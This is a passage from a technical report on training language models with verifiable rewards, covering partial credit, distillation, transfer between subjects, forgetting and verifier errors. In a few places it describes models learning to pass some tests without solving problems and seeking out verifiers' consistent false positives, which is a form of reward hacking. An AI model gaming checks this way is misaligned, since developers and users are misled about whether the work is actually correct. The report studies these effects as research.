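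The most obvious remedy is to score parts of the work. If a program has to pass five tests, the number passed can take six values and carries up to about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6). When the only score is pass or fail, a developer whose program fails learns that it is wrong, "but not where or why", as *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) puts it. The same paper notes that richer rewards need separate engineering for each subject.

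Partial credit can also teach a model to pass some tests without solving the whole problem. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Q, a terse programming language for financial databases. The reward rose with the share of tests passed, with a bonus for passing all of them. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems. After ordinary GRPO, 89% of its programs were valid Q. Its programs passed 27% of the tests on average, but only 5% of the programs passed every test.

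There is usually no test for a single step of written reasoning, so a second model has to score it. DeepSeek tried this while developing R1 but gave it up, partly because it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

With a learned value estimate, as in PPO, a second network predicts the chance of success from any point in an attempt, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. If the estimate is 40% before a step and 10% after it, the step gets −0.3, even if the attempt later succeeds. This method needs no new judge, because the network learns from the verifier's results, but the network's errors give steps the wrong credit. According to the 2026 reply to Ord, developers have tried value estimates on language models and GRPO-style training did better.

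A developer could instead measure the chance of success at each point by restarting the attempt from there several times. With 16 continuations from each of 20 points, grading one attempt takes 320 extra partial attempts. He and colleagues avoid these extra attempts by giving more weight to tokens the model was less certain about, while the final result still determines whether training makes the tokens more or less likely. Their method did about as well as others of its kind.

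### Hints and worked examples

If a model almost never succeeds, finer scores help less than a way to get some successes. Agashe and colleagues added two solved examples to half the training prompts, then steadily reduced that share to zero. On Q, the model solved 26.3% of problems, compared with 5.0% with ordinary GRPO. The share of its programs that were valid was slightly lower, at 81%, but many more of them worked.

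They also tested two small models on five puzzle tasks, and the examples raised scores in all ten combinations of model and task. The gains ranged from 1.3 points, on a task where the model already scored 96%, to 22.3 points on word sorting. With a different training algorithm, the same method raised the word-sorting score from 20% to 67% but lowered the score on a matrix task from 8.7% to 1.7%, so the examples apparently have to suit the task.

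*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a copy of the model that has already been through RLVR to guide training. In one of every 16 attempts, the trained copy replaces any token in which the current model is much more confident than the copy is. Training uses this attempt only if its final answer is correct, and the copy's guidance stops after 60 steps. The method learned faster than DAPO and scored higher, but a fair comparison has to include the compute used to train the copy.

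### Written feedback as a training signal

Many environments produce more than a score. When a program crashes, the error message gives the line and the cause, and ordinary RLVR ignores it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message to assign credit. The model first makes an attempt as usual. The trainer then adds the feedback to the prompt and recomputes how likely the model would be to write each token of the same attempt. The advantage of a token is

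A = log( probability with the feedback / probability without it )

If a token had a probability of 0.8 without the feedback and 0.2 with it, its advantage is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. The model can act as its own teacher because it's easier to spot a mistake after seeing the error message than to avoid it beforehand. This adds little computation, since the model doesn't have to generate anything new.

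On LiveCodeBench, an eight-billion-weight Qwen model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. It can also learn before the first success, because a failed attempt still produces an error message. On very hard problems, it found a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

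When the environment returns only a score, Hübotter and colleagues show the model a successful attempt from the same group as feedback. This method scored 70.2% across science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. It can't help if every attempt in the group fails, so Shi and colleagues give the model the known answer, have it work out a solution that leads to that answer, and use that solution as the feedback.

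Their results suggest that the denser signal mainly saves time. The table shows Qwen3 8B's best scores, averaged across five science and tool-use tasks.

| Method | Within 1 hour | Within 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.0% | 72.1% |
| Feedback from the model's own successes | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| Feedback from solutions reached with the answer in view | 66.0% | 75.0% |

The last method's lead over GRPO shrank from 12 points to three. After ten hours, GRPO was ahead of the method that uses feedback from the model's own successes on three of the five tasks.

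Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5, but only at chosen points in an attempt. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error but may still finish the task, so one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the bad call and recomputes the model's probabilities. The reminder makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely, and Cursor trains the model towards these new probabilities for that turn only. It still applies the usual reward to the whole attempt. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and for how the model communicates, but it has published no comparison with a run without them.

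### Distillation on the student's own attempts

If a stronger model is available, it can grade every token directly. In on-policy distillation, the student model makes an attempt, and the stronger model, called the teacher, computes the probability that it would have written each token. A token is penalised if the teacher gives it a much lower probability than the student did. Thinking Machines shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which a small Qwen model treats as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases that start the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which follows from the text before it.

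On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen team's figures for an eight-billion-weight model that started at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

In an experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The comparison therefore shows that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and that copying one takes little. But copying requires a better teacher, which the developer of the world's strongest model doesn't have. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*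 (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should use sparse rewards on models strong enough to discover better solutions, and dense teaching to pass the results on to other models.

### Dependence on the final check

These methods differ in how much they still rely on the verifier and in what else can go wrong.

| Method | Role of the final check | Other sources of error |
|---|---|---|
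| Partial credit from tests | Decides the reward | The credit given to incomplete work |
| Step scores from a model | Usually part of the reward | The model that scores the steps |
| Value estimates | Supplies the results they learn from | The estimates |
| Withdrawn worked examples | Decides the reward | Examples that don't suit the task |
| Self-distillation from error messages | Produces the feedback | The model's reading of the message |
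| Cursor's targeted hints | Decides the reward for the whole attempt | The choice and wording of the hints |
| Distillation from a teacher | None needed | The teacher |

With worked examples, the verifier alone still determines the score, so the method is only as good as the verifier's checks. Written feedback needs more care because the same algorithm can use feedback from different sources. In Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiments, the feedback came from running the program, whereas *MulFeRL* (2026) uses feedback written by GPT-4o, which introduces the errors of a model judge.

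In on-policy distillation, the score measures only how closely the student matches the teacher's behaviour, so the student can't earn a high score by fooling the teacher. But the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. The teacher may assign a high probability to a plausible wrong solution and a low probability to a correct but unusual one, and then training pushes the student the wrong way at every token. Where a verifier exists, developers can use it to decide when to trust the teacher.

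## How far gains carry over to untrained subjects

Developers can't build verifiers and training tasks for everything people ask of a model, so much of the value of RLVR depends on transfer, which is improvement on kinds of task not included in training. The amount of transfer to expect depends on how different the new task is from the training tasks. A model trained on competition mathematics might be given similar problems or a kind of mathematics that wasn't in its training. It might also be given another subject where a program can still check the answer, such as chemistry or programming, or open-ended work where no program can, such as advice on a difficult letter. A good result in one of these four cases doesn't guarantee a good result in the others.

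### New problems in a trained subject

The gain is smaller on new problems, even those of the same kind as the training problems. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 rose by 33 points on the training problems and by 18 points on new ones.

Results for new kinds of problem within mathematics are mixed. Cheng and colleagues tested their Qwen and Gemma models on OMEGA, a benchmark that tests whether models can go beyond familiar kinds of mathematics problem. After RLVR on mathematics, Qwen's score rose from 11.4% to 17.7%, while Gemma's fell from 14.0% to 13.8%. Gemma did gain two points on the more conventional MATH500.

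Gains carry over much better from easy to hard tasks in the same environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, compared with 81.4% for a model trained on the hard tasks. Easy and hard tasks share a search box, pages and buttons, so much of what the model had to learn was probably how to use the shop.

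### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on transfer between subjects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained one copy of Qwen3 14B on mathematics problems using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and another using supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model.

| Benchmark | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLVR |
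|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two copies improved about equally in mathematics, but only the one trained with RLVR kept or improved its other abilities. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 released models, though those also differed in size, data and much else.

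Their summary measure overstates the transfer. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives about 80% for other reasoning tasks. Nearly nine tenths of the gain on those tasks comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, so the 10.7% score is probably low because the model gave answers in the wrong format. With a starting score of 54.3%, the measure would drop to about 14%.

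Cheng and colleagues also trained this Qwen model on problems from the same collection, but its scores on some untrained tasks fell. IFEval dropped from 66.2% to 59.6% and HaluEval from 35.8% to 29.1%. Their model reached only 33.1% on the 2024 AIME, so the training runs must have differed considerably. The side effects of RLVR therefore depend on how the model is trained, even when the base model and the source of problems are the same.

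Gains on untrained subjects also depend on the model. The next table shows how the same mathematics training changed Qwen's and Gemma's scores, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
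| ToolUse (calling tools correctly) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | −7.7 | −1.2 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. A few of these changes are under one point and could be noise, but most are larger. Both models got worse at following instructions and spotting false statements, and both scored worse on two safety benchmarks.

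The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model had not. Before training, Qwen scored only 11.8% on CoQA, compared with 52.3% for Gemma. CoQA grades answers by their overlap with a short reference answer, so a model loses points if it keeps writing after it has answered. Some of Qwen's gains on untrained subjects may therefore be ones that any training on finished answers would bring.

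Losses can have equally mundane causes. Before training, Qwen responded to a ToolUse prompt for five facts about axolotls with the one correct tool call and stopped. After training, it made the same call, then requested the tool's output, invented more of the conversation and called the tool again, so the grader marked the response wrong.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain both gains and losses with their two-stage theory, in which an attempt picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training shifts the choice on similar questions too. With one training problem and two strategies, their result reduces to

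new odds = old odds × (odds on the training problem after training / odds before)^c

The odds are the probability of one strategy divided by the probability of the other. The exponent c measures how much the model's internal representation of the new question overlaps with its representation of the training problem. If c is zero, training does not change the odds on the new question.

Suppose a model can either work an answer out or recall it. In mathematics it starts out doing each half the time, and training raises the share of answers it works out to 90%, so the odds of working an answer out rise from 1 to 9. In physics and history it starts out working out 40% of answers, which is odds of 2/3. If c is 0.5 for both subjects, their odds triple to 2, since the square root of 9 is 3, and the model now works out 67% of answers. The success rates in the table are invented.

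| Subject | Success when working it out | Success when recalling | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 20% | 50% | 74% |
| Physics | 70% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| History | 10% | 80% | 52% | 33% |

On this account, the model has as much knowledge of history as before and carries out each strategy as well, but it gets more history questions wrong because it uses recall less often. Forgetting needn't mean that training erased anything, and a prompt that asks the model to recall the answer might bring the ability back.

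The theory is plausible, but it has so far only explained results after the fact. Nobody has measured c for these benchmarks and used it to predict which scores would fall. Cheng and colleagues observed a shift in Qwen's strategies, but only on mathematics, science and programming questions. They didn't do the same analysis for Gemma, or for the tool-use and instruction-following tasks on which Qwen declined. The axolotl example also looks more like a failure to stop than a poor choice of strategy.

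### Training on several subjects

If training on mathematics doesn't improve a model in every subject, a developer can add tasks from other subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable tasks in six subjects. They took 3,000 tasks from each subject and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on each subject separately and on all six together.

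Mathematics, programming and science scores rose even when the model trained on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it) rose meaningfully only when the model trained on that subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. They argue that web text contains so much mathematics, code and science that a little reinforcement learning on almost any subject brings out those abilities.

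That explanation fits the pattern, though the subjects also differ in other ways, such as the form of the answer. The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the model simply hadn't had time to learn the basic format. They continued each run until scores levelled off, and they found the same pattern in the larger model, which was better at following instructions to begin with. They also found that removing tasks of unsuitable difficulty improved results in the trained subject but harmed transfer to others. A developer who selects tasks only by how much they help their own subject may lose some general benefit.

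The order of subjects can also matter. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone. A model trained in the reverse order scored 2.5 points higher in science than the science-only model. Logic and puzzles again gained little from training on other subjects.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing subjects automatically during training. The method estimates how much the model is still learning from each subject and compares the directions in which training on each one changes the model's weights. If updates from physics and programming problems point the same way, practice in physics should help with programming too. The method then trains the model more on subjects that it is still learning from and that help with the others.

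### Open-ended work

Huan and colleagues call some of their benchmarks "non-reasoning" tasks, but a program can still score the answers. These benchmarks don't show whether a model gives better advice or writes a better letter.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested open-ended conversation directly. They trained Qwen3 4B on different sets of 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, and varied whether the reward came from a verifier or from a learned reward model that was not given the correct answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are conversation benchmarks in which another language model compares responses.

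| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

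Training on mathematics with a verifier made the model much better at conversation than the base model, but training on conversation helped about twice as much on AlpacaEval. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still didn't match the model trained on conversation, scoring only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. The reward model alone wasn't enough either, because it added little when the prompts were mathematics problems with one right answer.

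More surprisingly, conversation training, which has no correct answers, matched mathematics training on MATH500 and programming, though it fell behind on the AIME (11.7% compared with 14.3%). The programming result makes it hard to credit the gains in that subject to anything specific to mathematics. On MATH500, Yin and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors, not better formatting. They didn't report the same check for programming, where a 24-point gain from training with almost no programming prompts warrants one. The runs were also short, with answers of at most 3,072 tokens, so they show what a small amount of training brings out, but not how the gains from a long run would be distributed across subjects.

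### Forgetting in RLVR and in supervised fine-tuning

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting at equal performance on the new task, which matters because a model that learns more may also forget more. They trained dozens of copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with many different settings, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The models trained with GRPO got better at the new task with little change in their other scores, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning improved only with substantial losses on the other benchmarks.

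How far the model moved from the base model on the new task, measured by KL divergence, predicted how much it forgot. Shenfeld and colleagues use a small image classifier to explain why reinforcement learning moves a model less. The classifier indicates whether a handwritten digit is even or odd by outputting a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even one. Supervised fine-tuning teaches whichever labels the trainer chose, even if the model was unlikely to produce them. Reinforcement learning rewards correct labels that the model already produces, so the model stays close to the base model.

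The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment, and for 71% in the language models. The researchers then calculated which correct labels would change the classifier least. After supervised fine-tuning on those labels, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from which solution the model learns, and supervised fine-tuning can have the same advantage if its examples require little change to the model. Nobody can calculate the ideal examples for a language model, but the model's own successful attempts are a reasonable substitute.

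Cheng and colleagues' theory leads to a similar conclusion. It holds that RLVR favours every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas supervised fine-tuning favours only those in the demonstrations. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen's scores on ten of them.

Those losses were probably smaller than the scores suggest. Both models scored exactly 0% on a science benchmark, below what guessing would get. The benchmark limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and models that had learned to imitate long solutions may not have finished. Qwen also learned far more mathematics from the demonstrations than from RLVR, scoring 63.0% on the 2024 AIME instead of 33.1%, so this comparison doesn't match the two methods on trained-task performance, as Shenfeld and colleagues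 insisted on doing.

Distance from the base model is an imperfect guide to forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the one trained with supervised fine-tuning, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning had changed more of the internal parts that the old task relied on, and comparing outputs can miss such changes.

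*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that during reinforcement learning, a model can lose the ability to solve some problems in its own training set while it learns to solve others. In mathematics, these losses offset much of the continuing gain in pass@1, and pass@32 fell.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent has to learn the tools and rules of its environment as well as how to solve the task, and the tools may be different in the next environment. Xi and colleagues trained models separately in each of five environments and tested them in all five: WebShop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The 7-billion-weight model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the other four. A model with 3 billion weights gained 51 and 3.3 points.

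The averages combine very different results. Training with the search engine raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in the grid world lowered the same score to 10.3%. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list.

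However, training in a second environment barely reduced performance in the first. A model trained on WebShop and then on the crafting game scored 86.3% on WebShop, compared with 86.5% before. Developers who can build the environments are therefore safer training in each one that matters than relying on transfer.

Training in many environments at once seems to teach more general skills. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated almost 2,000 environments with databases and tools. As they increased the number used for training from zero to the full set, the average score in four outside test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. About half of that gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Gains were smaller beyond the first 500 environments. Training also included imitating 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so the improvement wasn't all due to reinforcement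 learning.

*EnvFactory* (2026), which also combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, reports better use of unseen tools as the number of environments grows from 50 to 75 to 85. The second increase helped less than the first, which the paper describes as diminishing returns, but a smaller gain would be expected anyway because the second increase added only ten environments and the first added 25.

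Adding environments can also add tasks. To separate the effects of variety and quantity, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models at Apple on different mixtures of generated apps, tasks and databases. With up to about 500 tasks, training worked best when they all came from eight apps, and with about 4,000 or more, it worked best when they were spread over 64. In their fitted formula, adding apps and databases raises the level at which performance flattens out, while adding tasks per app only brings the model closer to that level.

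This is the clearest evidence that variety itself helps, but it comes from supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts, because running reinforcement learning on every mixture would have cost too much. The result should carry over to reinforcement learning if the benefit comes from the range of situations the model sees, but this still needs to be tested.

### From small open models to frontier training

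Small experiments could overstate how far gains carry over in the largest developers' models. A base model often fails because it rambles or gives its answer in the wrong format, and training in almost any subject corrects that. A frontier model that already answers properly can't gain from this again. The Gemma results, with small gains in mathematics and several losses elsewhere, may be a better guide to such a model than the Qwen results.

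The benefit of variety may also shrink as models get larger. Szot and colleagues compared a more varied and a less varied training set of 32,768 tasks each. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use everyday apps, the varied set was better by 6.6 points for a model with 4 billion weights, 3.2 points for one with 9 billion and only 0.3 points for one with 27 billion. But on two other benchmarks, the largest model still gained about two points from the varied set.

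On the other hand, frontier models have seen more of every subject in pretraining, and in the Guru experiments, subjects that were well covered in pretraining gained most from training on other subjects. The large developers also train on many kinds of task at once. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar enough to use some of the same skills, a way of encouraging transfer that single-subject experiments don't test. A developer who notices that instruction following has got worse can add tasks for it or repair it with later training, as DeepSeek did for R1.

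Outsiders can't tell from released models how far gains carry over to untrained subjects, because developers don't publish the full list of training tasks. If a new model is better at contract law, the improvement could have come from training on mathematics and code or from thousands of legal tasks. A developer could find out by training two copies with the same compute and leaving every legal task out of one. If the two then did about equally well on new legal work, the legal tasks would not have been needed.

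## Errors and omissions in the reward

RLVR trains a model on the result of a verifier's check, which can differ from what the developer wants to measure. The verifier can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can check too little. For example, a program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong attempt with probability a (a false positive) and rejects a right one with probability b (a false negative), whatever else the attempt contains. If the model succeeds with probability p, then

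expected reward = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If the checker has a false positive rate of a and a false negative rate of b, a right attempt earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference, 1 − a − b, is called Youden's index, or J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference affects the direction of training. With 5% false positives and 15% false negatives, J is 0.8. Right attempts still earn more on average, so over many attempts the model learns the same thing, but more slowly.

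In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked this out for a simplified model of GRPO. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out. If it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. When they trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with deliberate errors in the reward, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

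The conclusion that errors only slow learning assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a fixed number of steps, slower learning means a lower final score. With a drift penalty, errors weaken the push from the reward but not the pull back towards the reference model, so the model settles at a lower score.

Errors also do more damage on hard problems than J suggests. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 20 of 1,000 attempts are right. A verifier with the error rates above accepts 17 of those and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 26% of the rewarded attempts are correct.

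| Chance of success | Attempts rewarded | Rewarded attempts that are correct | Signal compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.6% | 26% | 45% |
| 10% | 13% | 65% | 71% |
| 50% | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 77% | 99% | 57% |

The signal in the last column is the average gap in advantage between right and wrong attempts when groups are large. This signal also drops on very easy problems, where false negatives add most of the noise.

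With groups of 16 attempts and a perfect verifier, the model would fail every attempt at the problem it solves 2% of the time in 72% of groups, and those groups would not change the model. With the imperfect verifier, about 40% of all groups contain no right attempt but at least one false positive, so training on them reinforces a wrong answer. The harm stays limited as long as the errors are random and the wrong answers they reward keep varying.

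### Measured error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare answers with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they reject 7–14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of right answers. Many of these errors come from notation, as when a program rejects 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

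Test suites more often accept incorrect code, because a few tests can't cover every input. Models' pass@k scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 19–29% when researchers used 80 times as many tests. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct code. In one audit of coding environments, 62% of model-written replacement tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

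Verifiers that are themselves models vary more. In the table below, the first three columns of figures show results that Gupta and Joshi collected and the J calculated from them. The last column applies these figures to a problem that the model solves 2% of the time.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J | Rewarded attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
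| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 38% |

The language model and the reward model have similar J values, but on a hard problem nearly all the rewards the language model gives would go to wrong answers. AceMath was tested on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting data, so its error rate on a model's natural mistakes could be different.

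Errors can also be concentrated on hard problems, which an average error rate doesn't show. In one study, a model that judged solutions without seeing a reference answer rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Better verifiers have so far improved training less than their accuracy would suggest. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard answer matcher but raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Having a small model recheck only the answers the matcher rejects added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

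### Training with deliberate errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within a point of the 89.0% from error-free training, and with 30% it was two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

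Errors that affected individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best scores of two models by three to five points at a rate of only 10%. Inverting a whole group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a rate of 10% the average update keeps 80% of its size. If all the attempts in a group were right, their rewards are still equal after the inversion, so the group has no effect. But if the verifier wrongly fails one of eight right attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65.

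Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no problem was consistently rewarded wrongly. When a problem's stored answer is wrong, however, the verifier rejects every right attempt, which makes b equal to 1 and J equal to −a for that problem. If the model already gives that wrong answer often, training steadily reinforces it, even when J is positive on average across the dataset.

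Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether training on wrong answers harms a model, using answers that a Qwen model had produced. Earlier researchers had trained on the same set and found little harm, but Zhu and Kang rechecked it, found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed 16.4% of the set. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Its pass@k for k above 1 was lower than the base model's.

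Ordinary human mistakes in the training data have similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original set gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

The weak tests that come with real datasets can be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment in which false positives from such tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a developer could have identified before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

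A model can also learn to avoid consistent false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues marked correct answers to arithmetic problems as wrong if they contained a common piece of notation. The model stopped using the notation and then reached about the same score as with a correct verifier. Consistent false positives are much more dangerous, because a model can learn to seek them out.

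### Gains from random rewards

A reward given at random has a = b = 0.5 and J = 0, so by the noise formula the model should learn nothing from it. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Several other rewards that should have been nearly useless also improved it.

| What earned a reward | Change in score (points) |
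|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random or wrong rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. The 2025 AIME appeared after the training data of all these models ended. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

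Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to habits from pretraining and to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a rise of one fifth, a token can go from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random updates could then favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasons by writing Python code that it can't run. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training. More code alone wouldn't explain the whole gain. If success rates had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the score only to 57.6%, whereas random rewards lifted it to 70.8%.

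Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a simpler reason to distrust the scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently been trained on much of the MATH-500 benchmark during pretraining, which researchers call contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems in a benchmark published after its release. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from recovering a score that the model could already reach without the official chat format.

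Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards steadily improved performance on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Contamination doesn't explain every gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in Llama models as well, and argues that clipping has too weak an effect to cause them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated problems and two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after training moved on to more selected data. Both versions trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained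 2.9.

The results varied greatly between runs. With attempts written by the earlier version, one run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 such runs was 4.5 points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training probably brought out something it could already do, such as working step by step.

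This weakens many early claims about new training methods. A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5 model doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward, unless a random reward produces a clearly lower score under the same conditions. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used Qwen. Morris and colleagues raised a Qwen2.5 model's mathematics scores by training only 13 numbers. That result also needs more caution, since bringing out remembered answers may take very little information.

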